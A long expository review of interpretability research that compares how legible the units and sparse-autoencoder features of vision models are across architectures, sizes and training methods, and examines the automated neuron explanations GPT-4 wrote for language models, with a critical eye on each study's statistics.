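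The paper shows one low-scoring unit from each of the four models with the highest spread. Three of these models are versions of ResMLP and the fourth is GMixer-24. Both designs use simple layers to mix information between image patches, and judging by their labels, three of the four units come from these layers. The output of a mixing layer is tied more to location in the image than to content, so there may be no visual theme for a person to recognise. Four examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the second peak comes partly from architecture rather than from superposition or size. This explanation can't account for the differences among the many models whose scores form a single peak.

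### The link with accuracy

The correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its average MIS is -0.54 in the paper's figure and -0.50 in its text. For rankings, the values are -0.59 and -0.55. Accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 25% to 30% of the variation in scores between models.

This is compatible with the 2023 experiment, which found no such link with natural exemplars. With nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about -0.67 to be statistically significant, so an experiment of that size would usually miss one of -0.5.

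The correlation isn't a strict trade-off either. Zimmermann and colleagues list the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and MIS, and these are five of them:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 (newer training recipe) | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 (group normalisation) | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

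This ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet and has more than three times as many parameters, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. These are the best cases and don't describe the typical model, but they show that a vision model can be much larger and more accurate with almost no loss in MIS.

Accuracy may also be a proxy for other differences between the models. More accurate models tend to be newer, and newer models often have different architectures, larger training sets and longer training. The last two models in the table, for example, were trained on a larger version of ImageNet before the standard one. The survey compares finished models without holding any of these factors constant. Many of the 835 models are also variants of the same few designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated models would.

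Architecture could affect the averages in at least two ways. First, the type of layer makes a small difference. Linear layers score highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and then layer normalisation, which newer convolutional designs such as ConvNeXt use in place of batch normalisation. Second, the averages cover all units, so wide layers count for more. A model with most of its units in high-scoring layers will have a high average, even if each layer is no more interpretable than the matching layer of another model. The 2023 experiment avoided this by picking a layer at random before picking a unit.

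Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a different automated measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They collect the images that activate a unit most, crop them to the relevant part and represent them with a model such as CLIP, then use these representations to compute how clear the unit's theme is and whether the unit is polysemantic. They report that vision transformers are usually less interpretable by this measure, and so are smaller and less accurate convolutional models. The result for transformers is harder to interpret because their cropping method doesn't work on transformers and they had to use an approximation. But the result for convolutional models goes against the trend in the MIS. Colin and colleagues ran experiments with people on six vision transformers and found no correlation between interpretability and performance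 on any benchmark they examined, although this is a small sample of models.

The survey's main result also concerns accuracy, not parameter count. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) examine size more directly, but for a different kind of explanation. They compared 11 models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million, on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Five explanation methods marked the pixels that most affected each model's output, and two metrics measured how well those pixels matched a region outlined in advance, such as an infected area. Larger models did no better in most comparisons. On the COVID X-rays, the deepest ResNet beat the smaller ones in only two of ten comparisons. But one of the metrics stayed near its chance level for three of the five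 methods, so it could hardly have detected an improvement. The methods also explain a model's outputs, not its units. A model could have legible units and still score poorly on these metrics, so the result is at most a parallel to the survey's.

### Layers and training

Later layers tend to score higher than earlier ones. On average, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily through most of the rest and drop again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and MIS for convolutional and linear layers, but they first sorted the layers into 30 groups and averaged each one. Across individual layers, the rank correlation is 0.43.

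Wider layers also tend to score higher, as expected if extra units reduce superposition. The researchers take this as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more, could make models more interpretable. Averaging again makes the pattern look stronger than it is. For convolutional and linear layers, the rank correlation is 0.70 across five groups but only 0.24 across individual layers, and for batch normalisation layers it is close to zero.

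These figures compare each layer with other layers of the same model, so they don't show that a wider version of a model would have more legible units. Later layers of convolutional networks are also usually wider, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate, as the researchers acknowledge.

A training run gives better evidence about how accuracy relates to the MIS, because the architecture and dataset stay the same. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and computed the MIS after each one. The average MIS jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers. It then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

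The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, since even these help a little with classification. A blue image, for instance, is somewhat more likely to show a fish. Later in training, more complex detectors that are harder to read replace them. The paper illustrates this with several units chosen because their scores dropped sharply. After the first epoch, each unit's top images share an obvious visual property, but by the end of training the theme is much less clear. Because the units were chosen for their falling scores, these pictures don't test the explanation.

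The run shows that the score can fall as accuracy rises even when size and architecture stay fixed. But it is only one run of one network, and training time increases along with accuracy, so either could have caused the drop. The run also doesn't show that the differences between finished models have the same cause.

The peak after one epoch is higher than the average of any of the 835 models, including GoogLeNet. This makes some sense, because a unit that detects blue is very easy to understand. So a network can have a high average just because it hasn't learned much. Even before training, when the weights are random, the units score above chance, apparently because many respond to colour. A fall from that peak is a loss of interpretability if people find the later units harder to understand, but it isn't evidence that people understood more of what the network could do at the start.

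### Faults carried over from the forced-choice task

The MIS imitates the forced-choice task, so it also gives credit for choosing by elimination, which Zimmermann and colleagues themselves describe as one of two ways to solve the task. One can see its effect by rearranging the formula:

D = (fox's similarity to the strong references - bridge's similarity to them) + (bridge's similarity to the weak references - fox's similarity to them)

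In the example, the first bracket is 0.45 - 0.22 = 0.23 and the second is 0.36 - 0.25 = 0.11. If the strongly activating references were uninformative, the first bracket would be zero, but D would still be 0.11 and p about 67%.

Elimination probably helps more with some models than others. Colin and colleagues found a gap of more than 6 points between two models' baselines, which would be more than half the range of the survey. With the MIS, researchers could measure this baseline for every model by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range and rerunning the program. Until someone does this, part of the correlation with accuracy could come from differences in how well elimination works.

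The survey's results, like the main results of 2023, are based on query images from the extremes of each unit's activations. Two models with the same average MIS could therefore differ considerably in how well people can predict their units' ordinary behaviour.

The MIS uses DreamSim, a measure of overall visual similarity, in place of people. DreamSim may give a low score to several very different photographs that all show something being held, while a person may notice what they have in common. If more accurate models have more of these abstract units, their MIS could fall even though people understand the units just as well. The paper includes examples of units that the MIS rates too low and others that it rates too high. The MIS closely matches human scores on the nine original models, which suggests that such errors are usually small, but those models include nothing like ResMLP and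 no network at an early stage of training. Running the human task on a few dozen units from the most accurate models, and on the ResNet-50 at several points in its training, would show whether people's scores fall as well.

The researchers also warn against optimising models for the MIS. Such a model could score highly even though people still can't understand its internals, and mistaking it for a transparent model could be a safety risk.

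## People asked to locate and name features in foundation vision models

The 2023 experiment and the survey of 835 models both scored single neurons and channels. A model that mixes more features in each neuron could score lower than another model even if its features are just as easy to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* by giving people the forced-choice task on neurons and feature directions from the same networks.

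### Neurons and feature directions compared

The researchers used 80 neurons from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The ResNet-50 neurons were nearly the same as in the 2023 experiment. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activate it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of activations A as the product ZDᵀ of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each column of D is a feature direction, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each input. They extracted ten directions per neuron and kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, this would ideally be a direction for cats alone or cars alone.

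NMF serves a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers preferred NMF because the activations in these layers are never negative, and an SAE can learn directions with negative entries, which the layers cannot produce.

They ran three experiments and analysed the answers of 392 people. The first used the original design. In the other two, the weakly activating images came from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories, which made it harder to choose by elimination. For example, if the strongly activating images show monkeys, so do some of the weakly activating ones.

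| Experiment | Neurons | Feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with feature directions in all three. In ResNet-50 the advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the categories matched, which suggests that elimination had helped more with neurons. Directions from later layers were easier to recognise in both networks, but there was no significant trend with depth for neurons after correction for multiple tests. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

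The choice between neurons and directions also changes which model looks more legible. ResNet-50 and VGG16 are practically tied on neurons, but ResNet-50 is 3.6 points ahead on feature directions. VGG16 scores higher on the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which uses neurons and channels, by 89.3% to 87.4%. ResNet-50 is more accurate, although VGG16 has about five times as many parameters, so this pair does not support the idea that a higher parameter count makes features more legible.

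Colin and colleagues explain the change in ranking by superposition. They measured how far each feature direction is concentrated on a few neurons:

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer, L1 is the sum of the direction's weights and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one that uses all neurons equally. H averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons would score 0.40 and one spread evenly over 86 would score 0.45, so the difference is modest. It is also only indirect evidence of superposition, because features can be spread over many neurons without it. Colin and colleagues say in the abstract of the journal version only that ResNet-50's representations are "potentially more superposed".

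The advantage of feature directions over neurons is better supported than the ranking of the two models. The p-value of 0.016 for ResNet-50's lead comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The error margins reflect variation between participants, so a different sample of 80 neurons could shift the averages further. The study also covers only the most prominent direction behind each chosen neuron, not all the directions in a layer. When the researchers inspected the trials, they found that matching the categories had only partly stopped people from solving them by elimination.

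### Features for six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues dropped both neurons and the forced choice in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised models, which learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four are the same size as ViT-B.

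The researchers trained an SAE on the final representation of each model, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The SAE reconstructed the model's activations for each image patch from at most 38 active features. Each SAE had ten times as many features as the layer had dimensions, or 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models.

To compare features that do similar jobs, the researchers used the same images for every model. They grouped the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 559 broader classes and drew one photograph from each. For each photograph, they selected the three features in each model that contributed most to that model's prediction. They excluded features that were active on more than 10% of image patches.

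This step required an ImageNet classifier, so the researchers trained a linear one on top of each frozen model that lacked one. They estimated a feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the prediction was to that feature.

Each model has 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials, but the same feature can come up for several photographs. The trials cover 1,305 different features for ViT-B but only 545 for CLIP, so an average CLIP feature appears in about three trials. A few very easy or very hard features could therefore affect CLIP's score more than ViT-B's.

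Using the same images for every model makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but the choice of ImageNet may make it less fair to the foundation models. ImageNet supplies the photographs, the SAE's training data and the classification task that determines which features count. The supervised models learned to classify ImageNet photographs, while the foundation models learned from other data for other purposes. The foundation models' most useful features for ImageNet may not be the ones people would find easiest to understand. Repeating the study with photographs from another source would show how much this matters.

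### Clicking on a feature

In the first task, participants see a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. They then see a single new photograph and click where they expect to find the feature, so they cannot answer by ruling out a second image.

The program scores the click against a heatmap of the new photograph. A method called RISE produces these heatmaps by hiding random parts of an image and recording how the feature's activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than at the clicked spot, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score s is:

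s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to the lamps of traffic lights, and the mean heatmap value for a street scene is higher than the values of 70% of its pixels, so m is 0.70. A participant clicks near a lamp, where the value is higher than at 94% of pixels, so p is 0.94 and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click on the pavement with p = 0.35 scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click at exactly the mean value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance level. A model's localizability is its median score, written as a percentage.

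Random clicking doesn't necessarily score 0.5 on average. In this example, 70% of random clicks would land below the mean and average 0.25, while the other 30% would average 0.75, for an overall average of 0.40. Colin and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that random clicks average 0.5, but this is true only if the mean value is also the median. The later version drops the claim.

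The score from random clicking therefore still varies between features. It is lower when a feature is active in only a small area, because most of the image then lies below the mean. This slightly disadvantages models with such focused features, so it can't explain why they tend to score higher.

A more serious gap is that the paper reports no control with uninformative reference images, though the researchers ran one on the older task. The selected features matter for classifying the photograph, so many probably lie on its main object. Someone who always clicked on that object might do fairly well without understanding the feature, and perhaps better for some models than for others.

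### Naming a feature

In the second task, other participants see the same explanation, write a short description of the feature, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the hardest to the easiest to locate, and aimed for about three descriptions of each. The task measures what they call semanticity, which they split into two scores.

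Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. The program cuts out a small square around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs, and a CLIP model compares each square with the description. The score is the average cosine similarity. In practice it ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with images of a different feature scores about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

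Neither score measures whether the description is true of the feature. If a feature responds to red surfaces but its nine photographs all show red buses, several people might well write "red bus", which fits the images but not the feature. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that, for the models they studied, there is no reliable way to check directly whether a description matches an internal feature.

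The scorer and one of the tested models are both CLIP models, so the choice of scorer could affect the results. The researchers repeated the plausibility scoring with six other image-and-text models. The supervised ViTs ranked highest and SigLIP ranked last every time, even when a SigLIP model did the scoring. CLIP's place in the middle was less stable.

### Scores for the six models

The results rest on about 13,400 responses from 377 people, and about a third of the responses were descriptions.

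| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored significantly below ViT-B on localizability and both semanticity scores. The plausibility differences are small in absolute terms, but the usable range is also small. ViT-S scored 0.084 above the level for mismatched descriptions, and SigLIP scored 0.063 above it, a quarter less.

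People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate and people agreed least about them. Asking people how well they understand each model's features would therefore rank the models differently from testing that understanding. The confidence ratings span only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so this result doesn't mean that DINOv2 gave people a strong illusion of understanding.

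The order of the models on localizability depends partly on the heatmaps. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, followed by DINOv3 with 72.4 and CLIP with 72.2. ViT-S fell to 69.2, below both. DINOv2 scored 64.9 and SigLIP 57.8. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, but its lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large. The clicks alone are therefore weak evidence that supervised models beat the best foundation models, though the free-text scores also support that conclusion.

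### Model size and training method

The only comparison of size within a model family is between ViT-S, with about 22 million parameters, and ViT-B, with about 86 million. People scored 5.7 points higher at locating ViT-B's features than ViT-S's, or 4.6 points higher with the HSIC heatmaps. They also agreed more on what to call ViT-B's features, but plausibility was nearly equal for the two models.

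This is slight evidence that models with more parameters can have more legible features. It comes from one pair of models, and their SAEs also differ. ViT-B's SAE has twice as many dictionary entries but the same limit of 38 active entries, and a larger dictionary may split activations into more specific features that are easier to locate. Training SAEs of several sizes on both models would help separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

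The gap between ViT-B and the foundation models can't come from parameter count, because the models are all about the same size. It must come from training data, training objective or some other part of the method, including the advantage that supervised models may have on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Such features would resemble the alien abstractions Olah predicted in strong models, but the experiment doesn't test for them. A feature may also be hard to locate because it is spread over a large part of the image.

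The foundation models also show no simple effect of training data. DINOv3's localizability is 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. Its developers trained it at a larger scale, but they also changed the objective to encourage features tied to particular places in an image, which may explain the gain better. Nearly all the models are ViT-B size, so nobody knows whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would hold in larger ones.

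### Legibility and capability

Colin and colleagues conclude that legibility and capability are largely unrelated. They compared the scores with the models' performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, dividing images into labelled regions (segmentation) and working out which patches belong to the same object (grouping). None of the correlations was statistically significant:

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
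|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | -0.48 | -0.60 | -0.48 |
| Segmentation | -0.54 | -0.77 | -0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | -0.12 |

These numbers don't justify the conclusion. With six models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. A measured correlation of -0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly -0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation or a moderately positive one. If the true correlation were -0.5, about the value in the survey of 835 models, a study of six models would detect it only about one time in six. All six correlations for classification and segmentation are negative, which if anything hints at a trade-off, but the three measures overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

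The evidence better supports the weaker claim that equally accurate models can differ in how legible their features are. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet, but people scored about 8 points lower at locating their features than at locating CLIP's.

### Focused features and human similarity judgements

Two properties of the models did correlate strongly with the scores. The first is locality, which is how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. The researchers measured it by applying the formula for H to heatmaps, with pixels in place of neurons. Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because people can recognise a wheel if a feature is active only there, but have to guess which part matters if it is active across half a street scene.

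The second is agreement with people's judgements about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On the THINGS dataset of such judgements, this agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability and 0.85 with both semanticity scores. On the Levels dataset, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people about finer visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not correlate significantly with any of the scores.

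The paper calls these Spearman correlations, which compare only the rank order of the models, but most of the values are impossible for a Spearman correlation. With six models and no ties, it equals 1 − S/35, where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and is always even. The highest possible values are therefore 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83, which rules out 0.99, 0.91 and 0.84. The figures are probably Pearson correlations, which use the actual scores. The difference matters because one or two extreme models can produce a high Pearson correlation, and because a Spearman correlation would need to reach 0.89 to be significant.

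The researchers correlated eleven properties, including those in the appendices, with three measures of legibility, for a total of 33 tests. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

Another problem with locality is that the same RISE heatmaps determine the locality score, appear in the explanations people see and provide the standard for scoring clicks. If RISE produces blurry heatmaps for a model, that model will get a low locality score and its features will also be harder to locate. Plausibility also depends on the heatmaps, because they determine which part of each photograph the program compares with the description. Agreement uses only the descriptions, and its correlation with locality is barely statistically significant.

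### Changing one model's training

Changing a model experimentally gives more direct evidence than comparing six finished ones. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, used the clicking task on DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on people's judgements of fine visual similarity. The judgements came from NIGHTS, the dataset behind the DreamSim measure.

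| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS | Localizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 with extra training | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

The extra training raised localizability by more than 15 points, to about the level of ViT-B. On inspection, the new features were more focused and depended less on the surrounding scene, but they also looked simpler. This supports locality as an explanation.

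The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that fine visual agreement doesn't matter, because the extra training targeted that agreement. The two probably conflict because the six models hardly differ on this property, which Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, describe as "uniformly high" across models. A property that barely varies can't show much of a correlation, even if a large change in it would have an effect.

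The gain in legibility also came with a loss of 7 points in ImageNet accuracy, although DINOv3 shows that localizability can differ between models with almost the same accuracy. The study didn't include a version of DINOv2 trained further on something else, so the improvement could come from a side effect of the extra training rather than from the human judgements.

The analysis adjusted for differences in participants' ability and photographs' difficulty, and found that the 7-point difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant. The tests in the larger study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, treat responses as independent, so they may overstate the certainty of differences of similar size, such as ViT-B's lead of about 6 points over CLIP and DINOv3.

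### Differences between the autoencoders

People in these experiments judged the features that an SAE found, so a low score could reflect a poor SAE. Colin and colleagues checked how much of the variation in each model's activations its SAE could reconstruct, and how many features reappeared when they trained a second SAE from a different random start:

| Model | Variation reconstructed | Features that reappeared |
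|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| ViT-S | 71.5% | 64.6% |
| CLIP | 72.6% | 50.1% |
| DINOv3 | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 89.6% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 80.2% | 83.7% |

The foundation models' SAEs reconstruct more than those of the supervised models, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the foundation models' low scores. Legibility tends to be lower where reconstruction is higher. Based on the values in the two tables, reconstruction has a correlation of -0.76 with localizability and -0.94 with plausibility. The correlation with plausibility is stronger than any of the correlations with human similarity judgements.

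One possible reason is that every SAE had the same limit of 38 active features. If a few broad patterns dominate a model's activations, an SAE can reconstruct most of their variation with features that respond to large parts of many images, and people will find those features hard to locate and name. The low scores would then reflect both a real property of the model and the choice of SAE settings. With only six models, the correlation could also be a coincidence.

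When the researchers trained the SAEs a second time, about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 didn't reappear. They counted a feature as reappearing if its cosine similarity with some feature in the new SAE was above 0.5, a lenient standard that allows the two directions to be almost 60 degrees apart. When they kept only the features that reappeared, CLIP's score dropped from 79.7 to 76.4 and SigLIP's rose from 71.4 to 74.3, which cut the gap between them from 8.3 points to 2.1. Both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models.

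## Automated explanations of neurons in language models of different sizes

The survey of 835 vision models compared trained networks that differed in many ways besides size. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues tested the effect of size in language models. They had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons and found that the explanations scored worse for larger models. The lower scores could come from the neurons or from GPT-4, which both wrote the explanations and used them to simulate the neurons' activations.

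### From texts to an explanation score

To explain a neuron, Bills and colleagues ran the subject model on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 that activated the neuron most. The explainer received these texts as lists of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Atkinson and Feucht note that strongly activating texts led to better explanations than random texts did.

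The simulator predicted activations on new texts from the explanation alone, using the same scale. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the researchers could use all of the simulator's possible answers, not just the most likely one. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated activation as the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives a 70% chance to 10, 20% to 8 and 10% to 5, the simulated activation is 9.1.

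The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s, taken over all tokens in the scoring texts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose GPT-4 explains an invented neuron as responding to "words for films", and the scoring text has six tokens:

| | The | new | film | made | critics | laugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
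| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average about 1.67. The numerator is 63.3, and the two sums under the root are 51.3 and 83.3, so r = 63.3/√(51.3 × 83.3), or about 0.97.

The explanation misses the weak response to "critics", but this barely lowers its score. If the explanation were "anything to do with cinema", the simulator might predict 10 for both "film" and "critics". This explanation identifies both of the words that activate the neuron, but its score would be only 0.81 because the predicted activations are equal while the real ones are 8 and 2. Correlation does not depend on overall scale, so predictions half as large as those in the table would still score 0.97.

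A neuron's activations matter to the model only through their effect on its output, which correlation doesn't measure. Bills and colleagues therefore also used an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, let the subject model carry on from there, and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed:

ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(simulated, real)] / E[JSD(average, real)]

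JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The numerator compares the model's normal predictions with its predictions when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. The denominator makes the same comparison, but with every real activation replaced by the neuron's average. E is the average over texts and token positions.

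If the simulated activations shift the model's predictions by 0.002 and the constant average shifts them by 0.008, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.008 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than the constant. Ablation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

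### Scoring on top texts and on random texts

A small example shows why top-and-random scoring can rate an explanation much higher than random-only scoring does. Suppose the neuron that responds to "film" also gets a random text of six tokens. Its real activations are 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. On this text alone the correlation is -0.29, which is worse than chance. When the film text is included, the correlation over all twelve tokens rises to 0.93. The simulator still gets every small activation wrong, but the one large activation it gets right affects the correlation more.

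Top-and-random scoring mostly tests whether the explanation identifies what activates the neuron strongly, while random-only scoring tests how well it predicts the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text. The two scores differ especially for polysemantic neurons, because an explanation that covers only the strongest of a neuron's several responses can do well on the top texts but miss the other responses in the random texts. Atkinson and Feucht describe top-and-random scoring as a way to check the method on the assumption that somebody has solved polysemanticity.

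EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for interpreting models, points out that random texts are also a weak check on explanations that are too broad. For example, a neuron might respond to "stop" only when it follows "don't". The explanation "the word stop" would be too broad, but few random texts contain the word, so the mistake would rarely affect the score.

### Scores for GPT-2 XL

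OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of the explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of what strongly activates the neuron. It describes most of these neurons as not very interesting.

The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 for the 2023 work. An explanation with that score would account for only about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activations, since the share is the square of the correlation.

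People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so some of the shortfall came from the explainer. GPT-4's scores rose when the researchers asked it to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Larger simulators were better than smaller ones but still worse than people, according to Atkinson and Feucht. A person who read the same explanation might therefore have predicted the activations more accurately than the score suggests.

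### The drop in larger subject models

OpenAI's summary of the work says the technique works poorly for larger models. Atkinson and Feucht go further, writing that explanation scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. Neither account names the models compared or gives their scores, so readers can't tell how much larger a model has to be before its scores fall noticeably. Neither compares the drop under random-only scoring with the drop under top-and-random scoring.

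The scoring rule could matter considerably. If larger models have more neurons that respond to several things, random-only scores should fall further than top-and-random scores, because random texts are more likely to include the responses that the explanation leaves out. If GPT-4 more often fails to recognise even what the top texts have in common, both scores should fall.

Bills and colleagues also tested how scores change as a subject model trains, but neither OpenAI's summary nor Atkinson and Feucht's notes include the outcome. The outcome matters because larger models usually predict text better than smaller ones trained on the same data, so a decline in scores with parameter count could reflect better task performance rather than size. In the ResNet-50 training run, the average Machine Interpretability Score fell as accuracy rose, with the network's size unchanged. Comparing a small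 and a large language model at points in training where they predict text equally well would help to separate the effects of size and performance.

The procedure may also suit small models better. If larger models have more specialised neurons, 50,000 texts may not contain enough examples of what those neurons respond to. If a neuron responds to a topic that comes up in one text in 10,000, the collection would contain about five such texts, and about 15 of the 20 texts shown to GPT-4 would be about something else. A neuron that responds to a common topic would have 20 good examples. The specialised neuron would get a worse explanation even if it were easy to understand, and a larger collection of texts would fix the problem. Whether this contributed to the drop is unknown.

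### Whether later layers explain the drop

OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because later layers are harder to explain. Scores in GPT-2 XL did fall with depth. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trend for a method that represents each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. In models with an unusual activation function called SoLU, the graphs predict activations well in early layers, but their precision and recall decline gradually in later ones. Atkinson and Feucht also mention lower scores in later layers of BERT, an older language model, though these scores are for combinations of neurons and come from a different scoring method.

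Later layers can account for the drop only if a neuron's score depends on how many layers come before it, not just on its relative position in the network. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in the first layer of every model and falls by 0.005 with each further layer. A model with 12 layers would average about 0.27 and one with 48 layers about 0.18. The two models would score the same in each of the first 12 layers, and the larger model would have a lower average only because of its additional layers.

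If scores instead fell from the same starting value to the same final value in every model, however many layers it had, both models would have nearly the same average, so the decline would need another explanation. Comparing scores layer by layer in models of several sizes could distinguish these cases.

Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability lab Transluce, explained every neuron in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released in 2024. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, which doesn't fit the pattern of steady decline with depth. They found the same overall trend with three different explainers, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, scores formed two peaks, which suggests that these layers contain a group of well-explained neurons and a group of poorly explained ones, a difference that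 a layer's average doesn't show.

Choi and colleagues used different explainers, a different simulator and different texts from the 2023 method, so Llama's later layers might still be harder to explain with that method. But their result makes it doubtful that later layers are harder to explain in language models generally. The survey of vision models found that scores rose with depth through most of the network, though it used a different measure.

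Even if OpenAI is right about depth, it is still unclear whether people can understand the neurons. Neurons in later layers may respond to more abstract properties of a text that a short explanation can't capture or that GPT-4 fails to notice. OpenAI also suggests that a neuron may represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that people have no words for.

### Whether a stronger explainer would help

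The main rival explanation is that GPT-4 was too weak an explainer. This can easily account for low scores, but it accounts for the decline only if GPT-4's explanations get worse as the subject model grows, perhaps because the neurons become subtler. A weakness that lowered every model's score by 0.1 wouldn't make scores fall with size. If GPT-4's explanations do get worse, then neurons in larger models are harder for GPT-4 to explain, though a better explainer might explain them just as well as those in smaller models.

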